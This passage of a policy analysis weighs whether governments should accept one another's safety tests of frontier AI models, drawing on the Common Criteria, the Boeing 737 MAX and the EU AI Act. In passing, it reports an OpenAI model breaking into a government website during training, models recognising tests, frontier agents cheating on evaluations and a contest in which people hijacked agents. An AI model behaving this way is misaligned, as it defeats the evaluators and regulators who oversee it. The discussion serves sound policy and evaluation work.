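If all six states test at the same time, however, the model is only 30 days late and acceptance saves no time. Governments could therefore remove much of the delay by agreeing on a common testing period, without accepting one another's results. In September, the White House instead asked for American tests to come before British ones.

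The model also treats every repeated test as pure waste, although a second test may catch something that the first one missed.

### How many states count

According to the OECD.AI post, 11 jurisdictions have AI institutes or similar bodies that test models. But developers can normally refuse voluntary tests, and those that agree presumably expect some benefit. Compulsory tests best support the industry's argument, and there are fewer of them.

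The EU clearly requires developers to evaluate frontier models. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, comes close by requiring developers of models above a computing threshold to assess and reduce risks. China requires security assessments for many public AI services, though these mostly concern content.

Britain has no such requirement and is not planning one. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in October that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory independent tests, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that if Britain legislated alone, it could lose access to models from abroad.

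The United States is harder to classify because its tests are officially voluntary, but the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that they are voluntary "in name only". Conner (2026), writing for the website Lawfare, points out that because the testing framework is secret, outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. If it does, a developer might be unable to submit its model for a second country's tests, regardless of cost.

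Even six expensive tests would be a small part of the cost of a leading model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in 2024 that training frontier models that year would cost about $1 billion and that the next generation might cost $10 billion, as Belfield notes. The $3 million in the example above is 0.3% of $1 billion. Six times the highest estimate in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* is about 8%, but a developer could reuse much of its documentation in other countries. Mutual acceptance of tests is worth more to pesticide companies, which pay millions of euros to test each new ingredient.

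### Large developers and new ones

Testing would cost a smaller developer more relative to its spending. Belfield cites an estimate of $41 million for GPT-4's training run. A new company that spent that much on a model would pay another 7% for the six separate tests, but about 2% if states accepted each other's tests. The OECD.AI argument about new entrants is therefore plausible for a start-up that trains its own frontier model and sells it in many countries.

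Few start-ups develop frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology, in a critique of OpenAI's blueprint, put the number of frontier developers at roughly five. OpenAI would require yearly audits only for large frontier developers and CAISI evaluations only for the most capable models. Most small AI companies build products on other companies' models, so they would benefit indirectly if states accepted each other's tests, for example by getting new models sooner.

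In total, the few large developers would save the most money, because they release more models in more countries. The scheme's fees could widen the gap. If every developer paid a flat $1 million a year, one that released four models would pay $250,000 per model, while one that released a single model would pay the full $1 million. Using the expensive-test figures above, a small developer that sold its one model in only two countries would save $520,000 before the fee but lose $480,000 after it. If the scheme charged $250,000 per model instead, the same developer would save $270,000 after the fee.

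### The reply that compulsory testing is spreading

Developers can reply that the number of compulsory tests is growing, and that agreeing on a common approach is easier before each country has written its own law. Singer and colleagues give some support to this view. California's law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, and they expect many governments to want confidence that a model has passed suitable safety tests before allowing its release.

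Australia is the clearest new example. In June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into a government health statistics website during training. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new regulator and mandatory safeguards, including independent evaluation of frontier models (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026). Developers would also have to assess risks, report incidents and regularly disclose their safety frameworks (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*). Parliament had not passed the bill as of 11 November (Mills, *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests*, 2026).

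The US may also make testing compulsory. In October President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI wants fewer repeated tests, but its blueprint would make American tests of the most capable models compulsory if Congress adopted it.

If tests were compulsory in the EU, the US and Australia, acceptance would cut a developer's costs per model from $1.5 million to $820,000 on the expensive-test figures, a saving of $680,000, provided that all three wanted the same kind of test. This might not require a treaty. If the Australian law lets developers choose a qualified independent evaluator, they could give the same report to the Australian regulator and the EU AI Office. If it reserves the tests for an Australian government body, Australia and the EU would need an agreement to spare developers from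 repeating the tests.

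## Whether common tests raise or lower the standard of safety

If Australia and the EU accepted each other's tests, developers would save money, but if one evaluator missed a danger, both regulators could miss it. Supporters of common tests can reply that most countries don't test frontier models at all, so even an imperfect shared test would be an improvement for those countries.

### A common floor and its critics

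A state with no AI institute has the most to gain from a common minimum standard. If it joined an agreement requiring every model to undergo a cyber test and a safeguard test before release, it could rely on tests it could never have run itself, and its regulator would have a clear reason to refuse a model that had not undergone them.

A common minimum standard also gives developers less reason to choose a lenient country, and this effect grows as more countries apply it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that countries with weak rules could attract more AI companies and keep much of the benefit, while most of the harm would fall abroad. For example, a developer could release a downloadable model in a country that requires no tests, and people everywhere could have copies within hours.

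Critics expect that minimum to be low because, if every member has to agree to it, the least demanding one can veto anything stricter. Suppose most members want evaluators to make ten attempts at each hacking task, but one that hopes to attract developers will accept only two. The others must then settle for two or go without an agreement. Once the minimum is set, a government under pressure from its own industry can claim that meeting it is enough, and a developer that has passed has little reason to pay for more testing.

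Developers may also look for the easiest recognised evaluator, because it offers the same approval for less trouble. Gruetzemacher and colleagues therefore expect evaluators with low standards to win customers from stricter ones. They think the problem would grow over time, because evaluators who find few dangers see less need to invest in looking for them.

Competition between evaluators can sometimes raise standards. Anderson's 2020 textbook *Security Engineering* describes an economic model by Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole in which a seller picks a certifier, the certifier may demand changes, and customers then decide whether to buy. Sellers usually stick with one certifier and resist improving the product. But competition can raise standards if certifiers care more about users than the sellers do and no single seller controls what is being certified, as with campaign groups that certify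 sustainable goods. METR, which took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic, may meet the first condition but probably doesn't meet the second, because each developer controls its own model and access to it.

### The Common Criteria

Governments have accepted each other's security tests of computer products since 2000. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard, an accredited laboratory tests a product such as a firewall or smartcard against written security requirements. A national scheme then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. More than thirty countries belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) and recognise one another's certificates, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of how these evaluations fail. The seven levels of evaluation range from level 1, which requires only functional testing, to level 7, which requires a formally verified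 design. Commercial products commonly go no higher than level 4.

Under an older American scheme, the National Security Agency tested products at the taxpayer's expense. Testing could take two or three years, so approved products were always out of date. The Common Criteria follow a European model, in which the vendor chooses and pays a commercial laboratory.

According to Anderson, European vendors had already learned to look for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions, charge the least or finish soonest. In *How Certification Systems Fail*, Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) wrote that they knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, and that strict laboratories complained of losing business. The lack of revocations could mean that officials correct careless laboratories quietly. The complaints are better evidence that competition lowered standards, although strict laboratories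 had an interest in making them.

Strictness varied by country as well as by laboratory. Anderson wrote that people generally considered Germany almost impossibly difficult, while Spain and Hungary let their laboratories go easy on vendors. An evaluation in Germany might cost three times as much as one in Hungary. These are an insider's judgements, not the results of a controlled comparison. Anderson added that the problem would be hard to fix because no official could mention it in public without causing a diplomatic incident. An AI acceptance agreement could put regulators in the same position.

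### Why members narrowed the arrangement in 2014

*Common Criteria Evaluations*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, explains that members originally had to recognise certificates up to level 4. In September 2012 the CCRA (2012) published a plan to narrow that requirement. Its management committee wanted to improve the security of ordinary commercial products without much effect on their price or availability, and to make evaluation results comparable and repeatable in different countries.

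Governments, vendors and laboratories would therefore write a "collaborative protection profile" for each type of product, setting out its security requirements and how to evaluate them. Members would recognise certificates based on these profiles. For other certificates, they would have to recognise only the work up to level 2. States that wanted to recognise more could do so in smaller groups, such as the European agreement known as SOG-IS. All members backed the profiles, but two objected to the level 2 limit. The revised arrangement, ratified in September 2014, kept the limit, according to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page from Germany's cybersecurity agency.

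This was partly an admission of failure. In *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), a critic at the testing company atsec wrote that some nations had apparently decided they could no longer trust others' certificates at the levels they used to accept. A year later, atsec published a complaint that the arrangement had never properly specified what laboratories and national schemes had to be able to do, and had no detailed procedures for overseeing them. The Common Criteria website then listed 119 protection profiles, none of them collaborative.

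The new limits were still sensible, because members had to accept a certificate only where there was evidence that the tests were comparable. A profile could include requirements up to level 4 if its authors showed that evaluators in different countries could repeat the work. States with closer ties could also keep recognising higher levels. The EU has since gone further. According to atsec, a single EU-wide scheme has replaced the national schemes, which have been unable to issue new certificates since March 2026.

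Under the 2012 plan, a certificate based on a collaborative profile could cover only the security functions and assurance requirements in that profile, so the minimum standard for these certificates was also the maximum. A vendor that wanted credit for doing more needed a separate evaluation, which other members had to recognise only up to level 2. The rule made certificates easier to compare, but a similar rule in an AI agreement would hide the difference between a developer that did the minimum and one that did far more.

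Narrower recognition also reduced vendors' savings. In a survey reported in *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022), 45.9% of participants agreed that the countries where they sold products did not sufficiently recognise one another's certificates. Countries also disagreed on how long a certificate should last, with the US keeping products on its list for two years and other countries for five.

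The revision did not stop the gaming. Anderson argued in 2020 that vendors outside Europe had captured the system and were using the new profiles for marketing. The British government, which had helped promote the profiles, had concluded by 2017 that the Common Criteria were neither necessary nor sufficient for security. It stopped approving certificates in 2019.

*sec-certs* (2023) points out that researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in products certified at high levels. These cases do not show that mutual recognition lowered the standard, because nobody knows how many of the flaws a second country's evaluation would have caught.

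### What a second test adds

Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and any one test would find it with probability 0.6 (the probabilities here are invented). If two states test the model independently, the probability that at least one of them finds the danger is

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84

Two evaluators who use the same protocol are not independent. Suppose that three times in four the second test shares the first one's blind spots and adds nothing, and that otherwise it works as an independent test. The probability is then

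0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.66

Out of 100 such models, one test would miss 40, two independent tests would miss 16, and two overlapping tests would miss 34. More tests of the same kind would not help much, because even six tests that all shared the same blind spots three times in four would still miss about 30.

How much safety is lost when states accept each other's tests therefore depends on how different the second test would have been. If the second test would have been nearly a copy of the first, the states could improve safety by spending some of the savings on one better test. A joint test that found the danger with probability 0.7 would do better than the two overlapping tests, but it would need to reach 0.84 to match two independent ones.

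The same figures also support a common floor. A country with no test of its own and no access to anyone else's results has no chance of finding the danger by testing. Relying on the shared test would raise its chance to 0.6, a gain larger than the 0.24 that a country loses by giving up an independent second test. But if evaluators share what they find, an independent test in one country can protect all the others, so they all lose some protection when a strong tester stops.

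### Do separate evaluators find different problems?

The best-documented case is ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025. According to VentureBeat, red-teamers found 16 critical vulnerabilities before the launch, and OpenAI fixed them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI later found two more, previously unreported security vulnerabilities in the released product, and that OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

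UK AISI worked instead on the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities, which led OpenAI to change the product, change how it enforced its policies, and further train the systems that detect misuse.

These results show that a second government's test can find problems that earlier testing missed. They are weaker evidence that two evaluators have different blind spots, because CAISI and UK AISI were mostly looking for different things. States could keep the benefit of looking for different things by dividing the hazards between institutes, even if they stopped repeating each other's tests.

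The evaluators also had different amounts of time and access. CAISI at first thought the two vulnerabilities it found were useless to an attacker and changed its mind only after further analysis, so a shorter test might have ended with the wrong conclusion. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards and models with some guardrails removed, and acknowledges that some failures would have been much harder to find without such access. The two teams met about once a week from May to August as OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and UK AISI retested them. A developer that needed only one accepted test might have less reason to support such a long collaboration.

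A larger exercise produced similar evidence. CAISI, UK AISI and several developers analysed a public competition in which more than 400 people tried to hijack AI agents. They made over 250,000 attempts against 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against each, according to NIST. With so many attempts, though, the result may be due as much to persistence as to the variety of people taking part.

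The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives more general support, concluding that a red team's make-up, its instructions, the number of rounds and the tools available to the model can all significantly change the results. The testers' motive probably matters too. Anderson thinks reviews by people who want a system to pass are almost useless compared with reviews by people seriously trying to break it. Rival developers might be motivated to find faults in each other's systems. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, as reported in International Business Times UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*.

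Institutes could measure how far their blind spots overlap. Suppose two teams with the same access, time and hazard to investigate find 12 and 10 vulnerabilities, with 4 in common (invented numbers again). If the teams worked independently and every vulnerability was equally easy to find, the estimated total would be

12 × 10 / 4 = 30

Together the two teams have found 18 vulnerabilities, so about 12 would remain. If 9 of the second team's findings had matched the first team's, the second test would have added only one vulnerability. A large overlap could mean that few vulnerabilities remain or that both teams are missing the same ones, so the institutes would need to repeat the comparison with teams that use different methods.

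### Training for the test and recognising it

A common test gives developers an obvious target to tune their models for. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two answers. Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and it came second. The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd when the site added it. LMArena doesn't test for dangers, but a developer could prepare for a safety test in the same way, by training a model to refuse the known questions but still answer similar ones.

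Evaluators can distort results too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it "evaluation gaming" when evaluators favour tests that make a model look safe, whether or not they mean to. A regulator with only one result might not notice.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model showed signs of suspecting a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. Apollo Research found similar signs in GPT-5.5 in 2026, which suggests that the problem persists.

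Cheating usually causes the opposite error by making a model look more capable than it is. UK AISI reported in 2026 that it had found cheating by every frontier model it had tested for it, according to The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*. If members shared a scoring rule that missed the cheating, they would all get the same inflated score for the model.

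### Remedies and what they cost

Each of the usual remedies brings back some of the testing that acceptance was supposed to remove. In the invented six-state example with expensive tests, acceptance saved a developer $2,060,000 per model, and the table shows how much of that each remedy might use up.

| Remedy | Invented arrangement | Average saving lost per model |
|---|---|---|
| A floor that states may exceed | Two states each add a $200,000 test | $400,000 |
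| Confidential extra tests | All six states add a $50,000 test | $300,000 |
| Random retesting | A second state repeats one $400,000 test in five | $80,000 |
| Scheduled revision | One model in four takes both the old and new tests | $100,000 |
| Acceptance of mature tests only | Half of the $400,000 test stays national, so six states run it | $1,000,000 |

If common tests are a minimum that states may exceed, strict regulators don't have to lower their standards to match the least demanding member. This works best if the extra tests can later become part of the minimum. OpenAI takes a similar approach internally. Red-teaming takes a lot of time and money and its findings go out of date, so *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) recommends turning the work into repeatable evaluations where possible. If Britain found a new danger with an expensive test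 of its own, the other members could add a cheaper version of that test to the common protocol.

Confidential tests make it harder for developers to train for the questions and can reveal whether they have done so. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests in the known test but only 70% in a new one of similar difficulty, the known test has probably lost much of its value. Secrecy does less to stop a model from recognizing a test, since the model may notice that a situation looks artificial even if it has never seen the question, so evaluators would also need tests that look more like ordinary use.

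Random retesting costs less than testing every model twice, but it finds fewer dangers. If one model in five had an independent second test, the probability of finding the danger would rise only from 0.6 to about 0.65. The main benefit is probably deterrence, because a lenient evaluator would not know which of its results another institute would check. For this to work, the second state would need a legal right to retest and access to the same version of the model. An evaluator whose results repeatedly failed the check would also have to lose its recognition.

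With scheduled revision, members would replace tests that had become too easy or too well known. The table includes only the cost to developers of temporarily taking two sets of tests. Governments would also have to pay for the new tasks and negotiate over them, and the least demanding member could try to lower the minimum standard at every revision. Letting a majority approve harder tests would limit that risk.

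Accepting only mature tests would cost developers the most, but it resembles what the CCRA's members did in 2014. States might accept foreign results on automated hacking challenges but keep running their own tests of how models behave. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think coordinated independent checks will be important while the science of evaluation is young, so states would be repeating the tests for which a second opinion is most useful.

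Adopting all five remedies would use up most of the developer's saving. Combining a floor that states may exceed with random retesting under a different protocol would cost $480,000 in this example and leave about three quarters of the saving.

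## Regulatory discretion and democratic accountability

Extra tests and random retests can catch a weak evaluator only if regulators still have the power to order them. That power is part of regulatory discretion, a regulator's legal freedom to ask for more evidence, judge the evidence differently or refuse a product. Reciprocal acceptance has to limit that freedom somewhat, because developers save nothing if regulators can ignore foreign tests whenever they like.

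### Four objections

An agreement to accept foreign tests may limit a regulator's power to demand further ones. Suppose a Korean regulator receives a foreign report on a model's safeguards, but the evaluators tested them only in English. The regulator could ordinarily demand tests in Korean, but under such an agreement the developer could answer that the report already satisfies the law. Governments tried to guard against this at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's summary of the leaders' discussion, records that they accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders test models developed in their own countries, "without prejudice to the responsibilities and competences" of governments where the models are in use. The statement is not binding, and a carelessly drafted treaty could remove that protection.

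Societies also tolerate different levels of risk. Suppose two states accept the same report, which estimates a 2% chance that a model will cause serious harm in the next year (the figures here are invented). State A permits up to 5% and state B up to 1%, so A allows the model and B refuses it, although they agree on the estimate. If the report gave only a "pass" based on A's limit, and B had to honour it, B would be admitting a model with twice the risk its own law allows. B therefore needs the estimate and the freedom to apply its own limit.

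Real evaluations rarely produce an estimate of real-world risk. UK AISI's Zero Energy result shows how often a model broke into a test network, but a regulator has to make assumptions about attackers and defences to estimate the risk to a hospital. Those assumptions may reasonably differ between countries, so two regulators could reach different estimates from the same test even if they agreed on how much risk is tolerable.

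The third objection is that accepting foreign tests weakens accountability. If a national regulator tests a model badly, a parliament can summon its head, a court can review its decision, and voters can remove the minister responsible. They have no such power over a foreign evaluator. The national regulator must still answer for relying on the evaluator, but it can say that an agreement left it no choice.

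Finally, a foreign government may shape or withhold results for its own ends, even if the evaluator is fully accountable at home, since voters there may be happy for it to favour domestic companies. In June 2026 US senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that it had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. In the letter (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)), he also praises CAISI for publicly comparing leading Chinese models with American ones and for exposing security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Those findings may well be right, but a government that published the flaws of foreign models and withheld those of its own companies' models would mislead other countries even if every report were accurate.

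Intelligence agencies may also withhold results. Budd notes that the June executive order has the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers.

### What the EU could promise

The EU has the clearest legal power to test for itself. Under the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. In both cases it must first consult the European AI Board, where the member states are represented. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

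The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the practical rules. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights and hosting infrastructure, up to everything the developer's own employees can see. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record the tests, which should help keep the test questions secret. These are much better terms than most outside evaluators get from developers.

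Article 92 itself does not require the independent experts whom the Commission may appoint to be European. But the Commission must consider whether an expert has had contracts with the developer, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. The most experienced foreign evaluators have such contracts almost by definition, so they would have to persuade the Commission that they were independent despite them.

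The AI Office could probably promise, in a simple memorandum, to read a qualifying foreign report before asking for new tests. This would fit the EU AI Act well, because a good report makes it harder to argue that the available information is insufficient. But an acceptance agreement could not remove the Office's power to investigate systemic risks, because EU legislators granted that power and only they can withdraw it.

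A binding treaty could go further and oblige the AI Office to accept a foreign evaluator's factual findings and not repeat certain tests. International agreements that the EU concludes take precedence over ordinary EU legislation, including the AI Act. Such a treaty would normally need the European Parliament's consent.

The drafters of a treaty on accepting foreign tests would have to avoid weakening the Commission's other powers. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market only if it has at least preliminary grounds to believe that the developer has broken the Act. If the treaty treated an accepted foreign test as satisfying the duty to evaluate, the Commission would have to find some other breach. Article 93 also lets the Commission demand measures to reduce a systemic risk when an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious concern, so a treaty that ruled out that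 evaluation could remove the basis for the demand. A safer clause would count a foreign report as evidence that the developer had evaluated its model, but leave the power to investigate systemic risks untouched.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In aviation, one regulator's reliance on another has already failed seriously. Under an agreement between the EU and the US, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validates American aircraft certified by the FAA, its US counterpart, without repeating the whole certification. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains that the agency's team concentrated on the main novelties pointed out to it, new compliance problems, and differences between European and American rules. For the 737 MAX, the team looked closely at the new engines, the cockpit displays and the electronically controlled wing spoilers.

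Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, did not pay close attention to MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. EASA reports that nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS to it as new or critical. Boeing had also failed to identify the danger of letting the software rely on a single sensor. The US regulator, the FAA, certified the first MAX model in March 2017, and EASA validated it the same month.

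On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA ordered new instructions for pilots on 7 November, and EASA endorsed them the same day. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board. A false sensor reading had set off MCAS in both cases.

Europe then quickly stopped relying on the FAA. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, EASA on 12 March and the FAA only on 13 March. In April EASA told the FAA that it would review the flight controls itself, going well beyond MCAS. About 20 experts worked on the aircraft for about 20 months, according to EASA (2020). The agency's head, Patrick Ky, said they had "started from scratch" in re-assessing the original safety analysis, the trade publication Aviation Today (2021) reported.

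The review found problems that the original certification should have caught. For example, a fault in one bundle of wires could have moved the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, without a command from the pilots. Boeing had also not adequately tested how sensor failures would affect certain precision approaches. EASA ran its own tests in a simulator and banned the MAX from those approaches because the results did not fully meet its requirements. This is good evidence that a second review can find things the first one missed, but weaker evidence that a fuller European review in 2017 would have prevented the crashes, because by 2019 reviewers knew which systems to examine.

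Two days before the aircraft returned to European service in January 2021, Ky appeared before the European Parliament's transport committee. Six members spoke, according to the minutes (European Parliament, 2021). They could question the head of their own agency about its reliance on the FAA, but the FAA answers to the US Congress. Ky told them that EASA's involvement in American projects had steadily shrunk since the agreement took effect in 2011, and that it would now take a more independent role, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021).

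The agreement survived, and Revision 7 of FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* (Revision 5 had applied to the MAX) still requires each authority to give the other's certifications the same validity as its own. It still aims to reduce the second authority's involvement and measures progress partly by the hours that authority spends on each project. It also provides for sampling audits of past approvals, but auditors should not use their findings to question an existing certificate unless they find an unsafe condition or a breach of environmental rules. Ky's promise therefore seems to have changed how EASA uses its discretion more than it changed the agreement's basic terms.

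The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had the legal power to examine MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, but lacked a reason to. An AI agreement could fail in the same way. A developer might describe a new tool or a longer memory as a minor update, and a foreign regulator with the legal right to investigate would not know that it should. A duty to disclose every change that could affect safety, whether or not the developer thinks it important, would have been more useful to EASA in 2017 than a broader right of refusal.

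### Relying on undisclosed American tests

Unlike the FAA's certification standards, the US framework for testing frontier models is not public. On 4 August 2026, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish it and that only companies that might take part would know the details. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argued that the executive branch was choosing which products companies could release without oversight from Congress or the public, and that this had consequences for governments abroad.

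The government soon handed over 132 pages, but they revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce the key documents, despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy.

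The refusal covers 30 records totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Most are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release. The government says it drew those names from confidential customer lists, which is an ordinary reason for secrecy. It withheld the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July, partly on the ground that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It cited a draft executive order as the framework's legal authority, but withheld that order too. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

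How well a foreign regulator could justify relying on a test under this framework depends on what the US would show it in private. Regulators often rely on trade secrets that the public cannot see, so a regulator that had read the framework, the test tasks and the logs could defend its decision reasonably well. If it had seen the procedure but not the tasks, it would need some other check, such as a report from one of its own experts with an American security clearance. If it had seen neither, it could not explain why a reassuring result deserved any weight. But it could treat a secret warning as a reason to run its own test, even without trusting the warning completely.

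Before the European Commission fines a developer, it must give the developer the documents mentioned in its preliminary findings, with secrets removed. It must also let the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts see the full versions, except in exceptional circumstances. The US would be unlikely to hand over a classified evaluation on those terms, but the AI Office could still treat an American warning as a tip and then run its own evaluation under Article 92. These rights of access belong to the accused developer, so they would not help a member of the public who thought that the AI Office had trusted a secret test too readily.

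Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, said in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". A seven-page framework presumably contains few, if any, actual test tasks, so the US could probably publish most of it without helping anyone cheat. Other countries would then know which models it covers, who runs the tests and what happens when a model does badly.

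American groups want publication for the sake of US citizens. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for Democracy and Technology and other groups warned in their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that a lack of accountability would be inconsistent with democratic values and would probably reduce public trust. Foreign governments are in a weaker position than these groups because the Freedom of Information Act bars US intelligence agencies from releasing records to them under the Act. Those agencies include the National Security Agency, which shares responsibility for the classified benchmarks with the Treasury and the US cybersecurity agency.

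### Managed mutual recognition and other safeguards

In *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (2005), the political scientist Kalypso Nicolaïdis and the legal scholar Gregory Shaffer describe recognition as a transfer of authority from the state where a product is sold to the state it comes from. States almost never agree to make this transfer automatic and unconditional. Instead, they use what Nicolaïdis calls "managed mutual recognition", in which they negotiate the conditions each side must meet beforehand, how automatic acceptance will be, what it covers, and what the importing state can do if something goes wrong later.

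These terms can change as trust grows or declines. Two states might begin by automatically accepting each other's results on hacking benchmarks that both have run on the same models, deciding case by case on biological tests, and leaving out tests of how a model tends to behave. If audits went well for two years, they could start accepting biological tests automatically too. The aviation procedures already work somewhat like this. Simple design changes go through a streamlined process, and the second authority checks a sample afterwards. It examines more difficult changes before approval.

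Managed recognition is a general approach, and the other safeguards are clauses or laws that could be part of it. The table shows how far each would address the four objections.

| Safeguard | Power to ask for more | Different risk limits | Accountability to citizens | Foreign interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed mutual recognition | Kept outside the automatic group | Kept if approval stays outside the deal | Little help by itself | Audits may detect it |
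| Accept results, decide at home | No help | Full answer | A domestic official makes the decision | No help |
| Reasoned refusal | Kept, with an explanation | Kept if a stricter limit is a valid reason | Good if the reasons are public | Hard to use openly |
| Emergency suspension | Kept for a short time | No help | Allows a quick response to public concern | Useful once someone notices |
| Expiry dates | Regained at renewal | Limits can be renegotiated | Forces a regular debate | Gives a way out |
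| Parliamentary approval | Only if parliament insists on it | Parliament can set the limit | Strong at the start | Little help afterwards |
| Publication duties | Reveals what to ask for | Little help | Strong | Good, except for classified tests |

The most important of these proposals is for states to accept each other's test results but make their own decisions about the models, because a state with a 1% risk limit and one with a 5% limit could then use the same result and decide differently. It is also the cheapest for developers, who wouldn't have to pay for a new test each time. But a regulator that has to accept a result may have to rely on a wrong one. If a report put the risk at 2% and the regulator believed it was 6%, the regulator could decide whether 2% was acceptable but couldn't reject the estimate.

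Under reasoned refusal, the regulator may reject a foreign result if it explains why in writing to both the developer and the other government. An acceptable reason would be that the evaluators did not test in Korean. Few officials would write to an ally that they think its government pressured the evaluator, even though that might be true, just as officials under the Common Criteria avoided naming lenient countries. An agreement could let a regulator refuse any result whose logs it was not allowed to inspect, so that it could reject a suspicious result without accusing anyone.

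Emergency suspension let EASA ground the Boeing 737 MAX a day before the FAA did, but only after a second crash. With an AI model, a regulator might act on an early warning, such as a published method for bypassing the model's safeguards. The power to suspend needs a time limit so that it doesn't become a disguised trade barrier. For example, a suspension might lapse after 60 days unless the regulator published its evidence. Temporary suspensions would not help a state that permanently tolerates less risk than its partners.

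If the agreement lapses after three years, ministers who want to keep it must explain what it has achieved, whereas a government that wants to leave an indefinite treaty must start a dispute with its partners. But an expiry date would give developers less certainty, and a powerful state could use each renewal to demand concessions.

Parliamentary approval gives a parliament less control if officials can rewrite the agreement later. In 2017, a joint committee of EU and US officials replaced the medicines annex to their agreement. An AI agreement will need frequent technical updates, and a parliament cannot sensibly vote on every new token budget. It could insist on a vote whenever the agreement adds a hazard, a country or a duty to accept results, and leave other changes to a joint committee.

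Publication requirements help the public most. Governments could publish the agreement, the test procedures, the accepted evaluators, a summary of each evaluation, and every refusal with its reasons, while keeping hazardous test tasks secret. A state that refused to publish even its test procedures could still exchange warnings with its partners, but they should not automatically accept its reassuring results. On present evidence, results from the American framework would not qualify for automatic acceptance.

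### Regulators without their own tests

Supporters of acceptance also reply that many regulators have little real discretion to lose. A regulator with six staff, no evaluators and no access to unreleased models may be legally free to refuse any model, but in practice it can only admit everything, refuse everything or copy a larger country. An agreement that gave it full reports, the right to question the people who ran the tests and early warning of problems would let it make more informed decisions.

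This argument is persuasive about the power to ask for more, as long as the agreement provides those rights. It is weaker on risk limits, because a regulator that cannot run a test can still decide that an estimated risk of 2% is too high. It also does not remove the danger of interference. A regulator with no tests of its own is the least able to notice that a result has been softened, and an agreement would make its practical dependence on other states' tests a legal one.

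A regulator's abilities can also change faster than a treaty can. The AI Office had evaluated no models in March 2025, and by August 2026 it had the legal power to demand the same access as a developer's own staff. If the EU had promised in 2025 never to repeat a foreign test, because it had no tests of its own, it would have given up a power just before it became useful. Small states could protect themselves by agreeing to accept foreign results only until they can run a given test, and by sending staff to work with the evaluators in the meantime. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, could review the Boeing 737 MAX from scratch because it had kept enough engineers who knew how to do it.

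## Which governments support common testing and which resist it

A treaty can protect a regulator's discretion only if governments will negotiate one. Since 2023, governments have signed a series of statements on testing frontier models, and many want common standards or comparable results.

### Bletchley and Seoul

At the 2023 Bletchley summit, leaders agreed on an ambition to build up public testing capacity, share evaluation results with other countries "where relevant", and develop shared standards "in due course", with no deadline. They left each government responsible for models used on its territory, so a country that received a British result would have been free to ignore it. The US and the EU joined this statement on testing. China, which had signed the summit's general declaration the day before, did not.

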